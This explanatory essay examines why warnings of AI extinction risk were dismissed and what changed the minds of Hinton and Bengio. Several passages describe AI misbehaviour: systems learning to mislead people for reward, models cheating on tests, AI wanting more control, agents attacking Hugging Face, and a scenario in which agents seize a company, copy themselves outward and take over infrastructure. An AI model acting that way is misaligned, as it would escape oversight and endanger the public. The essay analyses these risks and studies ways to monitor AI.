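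In a later article, Etzioni named the evidence that should make people worry, which the 2009 panel had not done. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on an effective altruism forum, lists his warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. They include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and success on limited versions of the Turing test. One such test asks what an ambiguous word refers to. Selman's slides credit Etzioni with an example in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the program has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table.

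Language models now answer that kind of question easily, and driverless cars carry passengers in several cities, though not yet everywhere a person can drive. At least one of the warning signs has therefore appeared. The forum post objects that anyone who builds safe self-driving cars and AI doctors will already have solved simpler versions of the safety problem, so these signs might come with some progress on safety. This applies much less to the language test, because a model can pass it without anyone having made the model safe.

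## Why were people who warned called alarmists or crazy?

Before neural networks took off in 2012, the AI researcher David Krueger knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown. He thought this would be an obvious threat if it happened, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry about extinction. Ten years in the field convinced him that the main reasons were cultural and historical, he writes in *Facing ai extinction*, his April 2023 New Scientist article. He mentions a recent press conference at which the White House press secretary could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone.

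Krueger's explanation fits 2023 better than it fits earlier decades, when people had several good reasons to doubt the warnings.

### Good reasons for doubt

AI researchers had learned to distrust bold forecasts because their field had twice failed to deliver what it promised. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) describes a first bubble that burst in the late 1960s, when early work on machine learning and translation fell short of expectations. A 1973 report for the British government found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". In the 1980s companies became excited about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by following rules. That bubble burst too, when the programs proved inadequate for many of their intended jobs. By 1990 Russell's AI course at Berkeley had 25 students, compared with more than 900 in 2019. To people who had lived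 through those years, a warning about superintelligence sounded like another exaggerated forecast of what AI could do.

AI systems were also weak. Before 2012, Krueger himself did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. Even in 2019, Russell, who was already warning people, thought the field was quite unlikely to reach its goal within the next few years.

This was a good reason to expect the danger later, but not to ignore it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell imagines that astronomers find an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a way to stop it, because nobody could say in advance how long that would take. The comparison is a little too generous to the people who gave warnings, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, while nobody in 2005 could show that dangerous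 AI was coming at all, let alone when.

Some warnings included dates that were badly wrong. Good wrote in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. A researcher who remembered that forecast in 2005 could fairly discount the next one, though a missed date is little evidence of what such a machine would do.

The arguments were also informal. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarises the doubts of Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who examined the classic arguments closely. He thinks most of them rely on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments, and that they often assume a huge jump in a single system's abilities. Krueger adds that no safe experiment can establish whether an AI would kill everyone. Researchers who normally settled disagreements by running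 a program and looking at its score could not do so here. This objection has weakened as testers have found ways to check parts of the argument on real models.

Some critics still find the argument hard to pin down. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the people who worry about AI. They are hardly neutral, since they published the essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. But they have a point, because Bostrom, Russell, Omohundro and Yudkowsky each supplied different parts of the case and disagree about how likely the disaster is. The sceptics had not done much better, since very few of them, according to the summary of Garfinkel's work, had written out point by point where they thought the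 argument failed.

### Poor reasons

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) notes that Russell put some of the worst replies he had read or heard from AI researchers in a section of his book called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. A third is that nothing in the universe, including intelligence, can be infinite. Russell thinks these hardly need refuting. A calculator can do only one kind of task, the second argument would rule out every disaster that has not happened yet, and a machine would not need infinite intelligence to outwit people.

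The most common reply he heard was that people can always switch the machine off. He answers that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that, and that relying on the switch would be like trying to beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". His answer applies to a superintelligent machine, but it did not apply to any AI that existed in 2019, and OpenAI was still able to stop its agents in 2026. The researchers who said people could switch the machine off were therefore right about the systems they knew.

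Others said that superhuman AI was impossible. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a major report on AI's future, said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". According to Russell, it gave no argument or evidence. He compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspects the cause was tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against what looked like an attack. In his book, he likens such researchers to a bus driver who heads for a cliff at full speed and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first.

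Some people treated any mention of risk as opposition to AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He also thinks the argument is backwards, because accidents destroy benefits. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate it had reached just before the Chernobyl disaster.

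Russell's list of his opponents' worst remarks is entertaining, but it does not show that their best arguments are wrong. It also includes a serious objection from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who claims that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell takes this seriously and replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, yet people still decide whether chimpanzees survive.

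People also dismissed the warnings for several reasons unrelated to the arguments. Krueger thinks his colleagues brushed aside people from outside the field too readily, on the grounds that they knew little about AI and that their fears sounded like science fiction. It was reasonable to trust outsiders less about how soon AI would improve, but Wiener, Turing and Good were not outsiders, and appearing in a film doesn't make an argument weaker.

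The people giving warnings sometimes made this kind of dismissal easy. Russell took a public position in April 2014, in an article he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article reviewed *Transcendence*, a film in which activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor whose uploaded mind then threatens to take over the world. Sceptics could use the article to associate the whole subject with physicists and Hollywood.

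Fear for money and reputation also played a part. In The Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting to get him to tone down his warnings, and brought LeCun and other Facebook researchers as support. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. University researchers were also nervous because they knew what had happened to their field when people lost confidence in it.

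Discomfort is harder to document because few people admit to it, but Bengio has said that it influenced him. Someone who has spent 30 years on a technology has a strong motive to find a flaw in the claim that it could kill everyone, though any flaw they find may still be real.

Finally, many researchers did not know the arguments. Krueger found this from experience, and Field's 2025 survey suggested the same. People who do not know an argument can reasonably have no opinion about it, but their unfamiliarity does not justify calling its proponents crazy.

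A warning can be false even if people reject it for poor reasons, and ridicule is no evidence that it is right. People rightly ridicule the theory that leading politicians drink the blood of children, for example. Suppose people laugh at 90% of false alarms and 60% of true ones. Someone who gives an alarm a 10% chance of being true should lower that to about 7% after learning that people laughed at it.

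### The smoke-filled room

Krueger at first assumed that his colleagues must have good reasons for staying calm, which suggests how a whole field could look relaxed while many of its members worried. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested something similar. According to a textbook from the college CNM, they asked people to fill in questionnaires in a small room, released white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror.

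When students were alone, 75% of them reported the smoke. When three sat in the room together, five of the eight groups didn't report it, even after the smoke became thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to report it as students who were alone, about 98% of groups would have done so (1 − 0.25³), rather than 38%.

Latané and Darley also put students in the room with actors, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one student in ten reported the smoke. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the researchers' description of the other nine, who stayed for the full six minutes, rubbing their eyes and "waving the fumes away from their faces".

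The usual explanation is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only people doing the same. If ten AI researchers each privately think the chance of catastrophe is 10% but nobody mentions it, each sees nine colleagues who apparently think there is nothing to worry about. That looks like a lot of expert evidence, even though none of the nine holds that view.

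Some evidence suggests that this happened in AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports that he called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said that many people in the field had worried privately. He had an interest in saying so, and surveys are better evidence because colleagues cannot see the answers. By 2021 Katja Grace, who later led the survey of thousands of AI researchers, could cite a median estimate of a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as the destruction of the world, though few researchers were talking like that in public.

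### Does AI have a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, uses the smoke experiment to argue that people who wait for a clear sign of danger will wait too long. Most fire alarms are false, he writes, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

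Yudkowsky thought there would never be such a moment for AI, because people could always explain an advance away. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned, in part, that chess was easier than they had thought. Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once a machine impressed them in conversation. He replied that by then AGI would be nearly finished or already there.

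He also doubted that people who called AGI distant had good grounds for their confidence. At a conference, after most of a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said a robot would not be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said programs would not reach 80% or 90% on questions about what an ambiguous word refers to. At the time, they scored between 50% and 60%. Within months a breakthrough raised the scores, though not to 80%.

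Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had no real model of future progress. The silence is some evidence for that, but he makes too much of it, because people can be right about the long term without being able to predict the next step. A parent may not know which words a five-year-old will learn next month but can still be certain that the child will not qualify as a doctor within ten years.

His other evidence was an earlier survey by Grace and colleagues, which showed the same gap between tasks and occupations as their 2023 survey. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 44 years, and the same chance for every occupation within 121 years. He took the gap to mean that people were saying what sounded respectable. A reader suggested instead that the people asked about occupations may have pushed each date later to stay consistent, because they had first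 given dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs.

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) argues against Yudkowsky that fire alarms do not work the way he says, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. When a Woolworths shop burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She thinks alarms mostly help by waking people up, by giving them a reason to cite other than their own fear, or because someone in authority orders everyone out.

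Grace also doubts that the experiment supports Yudkowsky's argument. Three people who all doubt that some smoke means fire have more information than one, so perhaps they should be calmer. The smoke was harmless, so the students who ignored it were right. When Latané and Darley asked them afterwards, they said they had decided it was not a fire, not that they had been afraid of looking silly. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. Grace still thinks embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she notices the same paralysis when she imagines wearing a cape in public, so fear of looking frightened may be only part of a more general reluctance to stand out.

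In her view, people usually deal with a danger by talking about it. One person remarks on a strange smell, another agrees, a third gets up to look, and each step makes the next less embarrassing. People acted on the ozone hole and the risks of altering DNA though no single event had convinced everybody.

The years since 2021 have gone mostly as Grace expected. Yudkowsky was right that the evidence would stay open to argument. For example, the Hugging Face attack alarmed Cotra but left LeCun with "zero concerns". But Yudkowsky also expected that people wouldn't feel able to say in public that AGI might be ten years away until very shortly before it arrived. People have said so openly since at least 2023, so either AGI is very close or the embarrassment was easier to overcome than he thought.

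### Do the people who warn have something to sell?

After famous researchers and the heads of AI companies began giving warnings, critics could no longer call them ignorant outsiders, and many questioned their motives instead. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Popular Science that the May 2023 statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) collects similar reactions, including one from a retired nuclear scientist who called the extinction claim "BS". Some of the suspicion was fair, because the executives gave up very little by signing a statement that did not ask anyone to pause or make sacrifices.

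Lovely checked what the heads of the largest technology companies had said by December 2024 and found that only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told a journalist that AI was no different from how microwaves work. If talk of extinction helped sell AI, the companies with the most AI to sell should have been the most eager to talk about it.

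This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about a young company, which may need attention more than Amazon does. The critics' best example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023, when OpenAI was near the top of the industry, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on AI's future does not mention extinction. A commenter on Lovely's article thinks Altman used the fear to raise money and dropped it when it became inconvenient. Lovely guesses that Altman believed it in 2015, but largely accepts that someone may have exploited such fears at least once.

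LeCun has argued both for and against the idea that frightening talk about AI is good marketing. In May 2026 he told people not to listen to chief executives, because they gain from making their own products sound powerful, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). In October he told Forlini that saying AI can kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The May remark was about forecasts of job losses, so he may think that those forecasts help sell AI and talk of extinction does not. But if he is right that such talk is bad marketing, the people who warn of extinction are not doing it to increase sales.

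Marketing also doesn't explain the signatories who had nothing to sell. Bengio and Russell, who both signed in 2023, are university professors. A warning can bring professors fame and research grants, but Jacob Coxon went without company shares to give his. Forlini also mentions a Financial Times report that some staff at UK AISI and the leading AI companies had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. People don't usually do that for a marketing campaign, which suggests that the fear is sincere, though it could still be mistaken.

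The second accusation is that companies spread fear to get rules that would shut out their rivals. Andrew Ng made it in 2023, saying that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Rules could plausibly have this effect. A licence that costs $10 million a year is 1% of the income of a company that earns $1 billion, but twice the income of a start-up that earns $5 million. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* also quotes Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, but he suggested only that people who warn might be helping big companies *unintentionally*. That would be a reason to write the rules carefully, but not evidence of bad motives.

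The companies' behaviour does not fit Ng's accusation very well. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the most powerful models, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Altman talked about pulling out of the European Union over its proposed rules a few weeks before he signed the statement on extinction. A company could still welcome mild rules that burden its rivals while fighting strict ones, so this evidence does not clear any particular company. The critics have interests too. Tan invests in start-ups, and in 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away.

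The third accusation is that people who warn are driven by ideology, usually effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by how much good money and effort can be expected to do. LeCun calls it "super toxic" and says its followers in AI laboratories suffer from "paranoia". In the same interview with Forlini he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "completely deluded" and later "crazy". Amodei denies being an effective altruist, but LeCun points out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two charitable organisations close to the movement.

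LeCun had earlier made a more careful version of the charge. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes his complaint that Amodei is a doomer who "keeps working on 'AGI'". LeCun saw only two explanations. Either Amodei was dishonest or corrupt, or he thought he alone was enlightened enough to be trusted with the technology. Another possible explanation is that Amodei expects others to build AGI whatever he does and would rather have a cautious company among the leaders. That belief is convenient for someone who runs such a company, and it may be wrong, but a sane and honest person could hold it.

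Effective altruism has influenced many people's worries about AI. Many of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, had been to its meetups. Members of the movement share friends, funders and reading lists, so they do not reach their conclusions independently, and a hundred of them worrying is much weaker evidence than the same worry among a hundred people with no such ties. But Wiener and Turing gave their warnings half a century before the movement existed. Its influence also does little to explain the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, who had been leading AI researchers for decades before they began to warn the public about extinction in 2023.

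## What changed the minds of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio?

Hinton doubted that people could control a machine cleverer than themselves long before he warned the public. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom after a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton did not expect anyone to achieve AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

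The reporter then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but he knew of few other cases in which the less intelligent party was in charge.

He therefore already accepted one of the main premises of the loss-of-control argument, but he thought the problem was at least 55 years away. By 2023 he had changed his mind about the timing. That May he resigned as a vice president of Google so he could talk about the dangers, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. In The New Yorker's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". According to a TIME profile of Bengio, both men then expected AI to outperform people at every task within 5 to 20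 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Even 2043 is 27 years before the earliest date Hinton would consider in 2015.

### Why digital minds might learn faster than brains

Hinton also came to think that digital networks might be a better form of intelligence than brains. He explained why in a talk at Cambridge in May 2023. Bengio summarizes the argument in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from the same year about his own change of mind.

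Computers calculate exactly, so a thousand machines can run identical copies of one network. Each machine uses a different thousandth of the data to calculate how the network's weights should change. The machines then average those changes and apply the result to every copy, so each copy learns from all the data. People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains are wired alike, and the strength of a connection in one would be useless in another, so they have to put what they know into words.

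Bengio puts the rate of human speech at about 39 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A link that carries 400 billion bits a second, which is realistic in a modern data centre, could send all the weights of a trillion-weight network in 40 seconds if each weight takes 16 bits to record. Someone reading them aloud at 39 bits a second without stopping would need about 13,000 years.

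That makes the link about ten billion times faster, but the comparison exaggerates the advantage. A sentence such as "those berries are poisonous" contains very few bits but can save a life, because the listener already knows what berries and poison are. Much of what the copies send each other is redundant or nearly worthless. Even if only one part in a million were useful, though, the copies would share knowledge 10,000 times faster than people can by talking.

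Bengio concludes that a machine that merely matched the principles of human intelligence would "automatically" become superhuman. This seems right for anything that can be learned from existing data, but less convincing where knowledge depends on slow experiments such as drug trials. Copies of a model also pool their weights mainly during training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face instead exchanged messages and files, much as people do, but faster.

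The argument is about ability, and a fast learner could still be harmless. To explain why AI could be dangerous, Hinton relies on instrumental convergence. He told Rothman, in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that the subgoal "get more control" helps with almost every goal, and that nobody knows how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting control.

### How Bengio accepted the argument and carried on

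Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019. He writes that he understood the argument about misalignment intellectually but had "not fully digested" what it meant for him and his career. He still thought AI was on a good course, as long as governments dealt with discrimination and banned autonomous weapons. He cared about the social effects of his work and had helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, but he thought loss of control would matter only in a distant future.

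He gives several reasons for this. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly well before any danger arrived. He also thought human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current systems, so he saw little prospect of designing safety measures for it yet. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars rested on much the same assumptions.

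When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. It had largely mastered language, which he and many of his colleagues had not expected. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. Bengio had argued in his own papers that neural networks lacked some of the ingredients for this, and he had spent more than two years trying to supply them. Yet OpenAI had probably improved the model mostly with more computing power and more or better data.

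The result gave him good reason to change his mind because it contradicted his own published view. If AI already had the ingredients he had thought were missing, or if his own research might soon supply the rest, human-level AI could be close. He revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. The result also undermined his other reasons for not worrying. If AI like GPT-4 could lead to human-level systems, the benefits might not come long before the danger, and researchers no longer had to wait for an unknown design before working on safety.

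He also noticed that people could turn a harmless chatbot into a malicious one with a few instructions or a little cheap extra training. A program called AutoGPT had turned a chatbot into an agent that acted on the internet. He signed an open letter in March 2023, began reading more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio thinks his reasons for carrying on for four years after reading Russell were partly psychological. He had built his identity around doing something useful for humanity, and it was painful to think he might have been contributing to something very destructive. TIME quotes him comparing it to learning that you have been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". People in that position tend to brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. In an interview for *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found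 a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he called this motivated cognition and said it lasted until the question of his children's future "exploded in my face".

People do not always judge their own motives accurately, and Bengio's reasons for calm in 2019 were respectable and shared by many experts. Strong feelings can also bias someone towards alarm. Bengio writes movingly about his grandson, who was 20 months old at the time, and admits that his thinking probably still contains biases.

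### Why the same evidence did not move LeCun

LeCun also saw ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he knew as much as Hinton and Bengio about how such systems work. He drew a different conclusion because he started from different beliefs. In 2019, Bengio accepted Russell's argument in principle, while LeCun publicly disputed it with Russell on Facebook. Bengio's main remaining question was when advanced AI would arrive, and GPT-4 helped him answer it. LeCun thought designers could build in safeguards whenever it arrived, and that language models were the wrong way to build it.

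Suppose two researchers both raise their estimate of the chance of human-level AI within 20 years from 10% to 90%. One thinks such AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the risk rises from 2% to 18%. The other puts that chance at 0.01%, so the risk rises from 0.001% to 0.009%. Both risks have grown ninefold, but only the first researcher has a reason to resign from Google, as Hinton did. LeCun did not raise his estimate that human-level AI would arrive soon, because he did not take fluent language as a sign that it was near.

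Bengio's psychological explanation could also apply to LeCun, who had the same kind of career to be proud of and worked for Meta at the time. But it can explain why LeCun is wrong only if other evidence or arguments show that he is. LeCun could just as easily say that Hinton and Bengio were frightened by a machine that talked well.

### Bengio's remedy

By January 2026 Bengio was more hopeful "by a big margin" than he had been a year earlier, and very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. His confidence came from work at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025. Goldman reports that its backers include the Gates Foundation and two funders that specialise in existential risk.

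LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Developers train today's models to be helpful or to complete tasks, and a system rewarded for results can learn to mislead people to get the reward. Bengio would instead train a system only to understand the world and give honest probabilities, without rewarding it for pleasing anyone or for what happens as a result of its answers. It could help with research and oversee agents. For example, if an agent tried to run a command on a company's server, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and ordinary software would block the command if that chance was above a fixed limit.

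A predictor that gains nothing by lying would remove one of the biggest worries about using AI to supervise AI. It could still be wrong, and like LeCun's guardrails it might miss the harm in one of the many plans an agent tried. People could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most likely achieve a goal and then carrying it out. Bengio accepts that a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands, and says this is partly why LawZero has a board that includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He also concedes that few others who worry about catastrophic risk share his optimism.

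His warnings became more urgent later in the year. In September he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A week later, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the companies were not trapped in a race, as they claimed, and could slow down if they chose. By late November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he was warning of a race "towards huge dangers".

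He was still optimistic, and also told the Security Council he was confident that people can create AI that stays under their control. He is hopeful that a solution exists but worried that companies will build something dangerous before they have it. In January he had expected to be ready "in a reasonable number of years", but the incidents of the following summer suggested that he might not have that long.

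LawZero also gives Bengio an interest he did not have in 2023. The Korea Times reports that it has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. Funders have a reason to support it only if they believe that AI is dangerous and that Bengio's approach might make it safer. The money can't explain his alarm, which came before it, but his optimism about the remedy came afterwards and deserves a little more suspicion.

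### What Hinton thinks might help

Hinton has no comparable technical programme, but he has an idea for one that goes back to his 2015 remark about mothers. Madata.GR's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* (2026) reports that he told a conference he doubted tech companies could keep people dominant over AI, and proposed giving it "maternal instincts" instead. A mother is far more capable than her baby, but she looks after it because she cares about it. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that in October he urged developers to make that concern last, but questioned whether it would survive in a system that could rewrite its own code.

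Omohundro's account of AI drives is somewhat reassuring here, because a system that cared about people would have a reason to protect that goal when it changed itself. Giving it that goal in the first place is harder. Evolution took millions of years to make mothers care for their children, and developers can't yet reliably stop a model from cheating in a test.

Hinton's political proposals are more concrete. He wants independent evaluators to test models, and Ma reports his view that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In an interview on 6 October he favoured a system like the one for new medicines, in which a company must prove that a product is safe before releasing it. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) adds that he thinks there may be only one or two years left to prepare. He does not expect AI development to stop, and he uses AI himself. He had GPT test his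 30-year-old idea for an algorithm, and it designed and ran the experiment in minutes instead of about a week.

Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and never meant to release most of them. Bengio's version covers this case. He told the Security Council that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy.

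Hinton's tone varies a good deal. Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, reports that he somewhat regrets his life's work. In the headline, he says he is not a doomer and puts the chance that AI will destroy us at 1%. That is far below the 10–20% he gave in 2024, though the headline gives no time span. Two weeks later he said people might have been better off never developing AI. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, also reports his warning of a large-scale incident this year or next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. Humanity would recover, and the incident might even frighten governments into acting.

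### Paul Christiano moves the date forward

Paul Christiano had long been concerned about the risks of AI. He co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, led alignment work at OpenAI, and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

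Christiano was more specific in November. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year unless developers slow down. He fears something like the Hugging Face attack on a much larger scale. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a version in which agents inside an AI company take control of it and copy themselves to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet. Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models from theft, because a rival state that stole a model could continue even if its developer stopped. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

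Unlike Hinton and Bengio, Christiano has spent his career on this problem, and he has worked on it inside a leading company. He was speaking for himself, but he is a new member of OpenAI's board, and a pause would be costly for OpenAI. But he has long believed the danger was serious, so his statement is evidence mainly about timing.

His forecast will at least be easy to check. If such a system exists by November 2027, the result will favour him by 33 to 1 over a sceptic who gave it a 1% chance. If it doesn't, the sceptic will gain an advantage of only about 1.5 to 1, because Christiano also thought this outcome was more likely. If companies do slow down, the forecast no longer applies.

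### How much is a pioneer's reversal worth?

A scientist has little obvious reason to say his life's work may be a terrible mistake unless he believes it. This makes Hinton's and Bengio's reversals better evidence than Sam Altman's, since Altman became less worried about extinction as his company grew. But Hinton and Bengio sacrificed less than it seems, because Hinton was 75 when he left Google and warning people has made both men far more famous outside computer science.

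Two reversals are also less than twice as much evidence as one. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", but they were reacting to the same chatbots in the same few months, and Hinton had been his mentor. Suppose a reader is 5% confident that the danger is serious, and thinks a pioneer is three times as likely to change his mind if the danger is serious than if it isn't. The first reversal should raise that 5% to about 14%. An independent second reversal would raise it to 32%, but if the overlap makes the second reversal only one and a half times as likely, the result is 19%. These ratios are guesses. News coverage also skews the evidence, because it features pioneers who change their minds and leaves out the many researchers who looked at GPT-4 and stayed calm.

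Both men later said they had been badly wrong about timing. That is a reason to rely less on their new dates and more on the evidence that changed their minds, which other people can examine. Progress since 2023 has supported Bengio's conclusion that language models could learn to reason much better than he had thought.

Their expertise is most useful for judging how capable neural networks might become and how training shapes them. It doesn't qualify them to judge whether a pathogen could kill everyone, whether governments would give in to commercial pressure, or how quickly an army would hand its weapons to machines. Bengio acknowledges part of this when he writes that AI researchers are used to settling questions by experiment, but here they have to reason more like social scientists, with much less certainty.

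Hinton has already made one well-known mistake of this kind. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has attacked his past predictions. The most famous dates from 2016, when Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. AI did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who do many other tasks and now often use the software themselves.

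## What have public warnings by AI pioneers changed?

It is hard to tell what the warnings achieved, because by the time Hinton left Google in May 2023, millions of people had used ChatGPT and could see for themselves that a machine could write and argue. Hinton's warnings, people's experience with chatbots and voters' concern about electricity bills may each have contributed to a law passed in 2025. The best clues are what was already under way before each warning and the reasons people gave for acting.

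### Two letters in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not calling for a pause on all AI research or on products already on the market. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

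No company paused. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting an early draft of the letter, not agreeing to pause. Google announced in May that it was training its Gemini model. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter and unveiled it in July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

The letter may have had more effect on public debate. Krueger recalled in New Scientist that at the end of March, the White House press secretary laughed when a reporter asked about AI killing everyone. When reporters asked her about extinction again two months later, she replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of our time and that its risks had to be dealt with first.

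The second time, they asked her about the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that day, counted more than 350 signatories, among them Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that his government was looking at it very carefully. The statement clearly prompted both responses, but it also made them easy to give because it contained no specific request.

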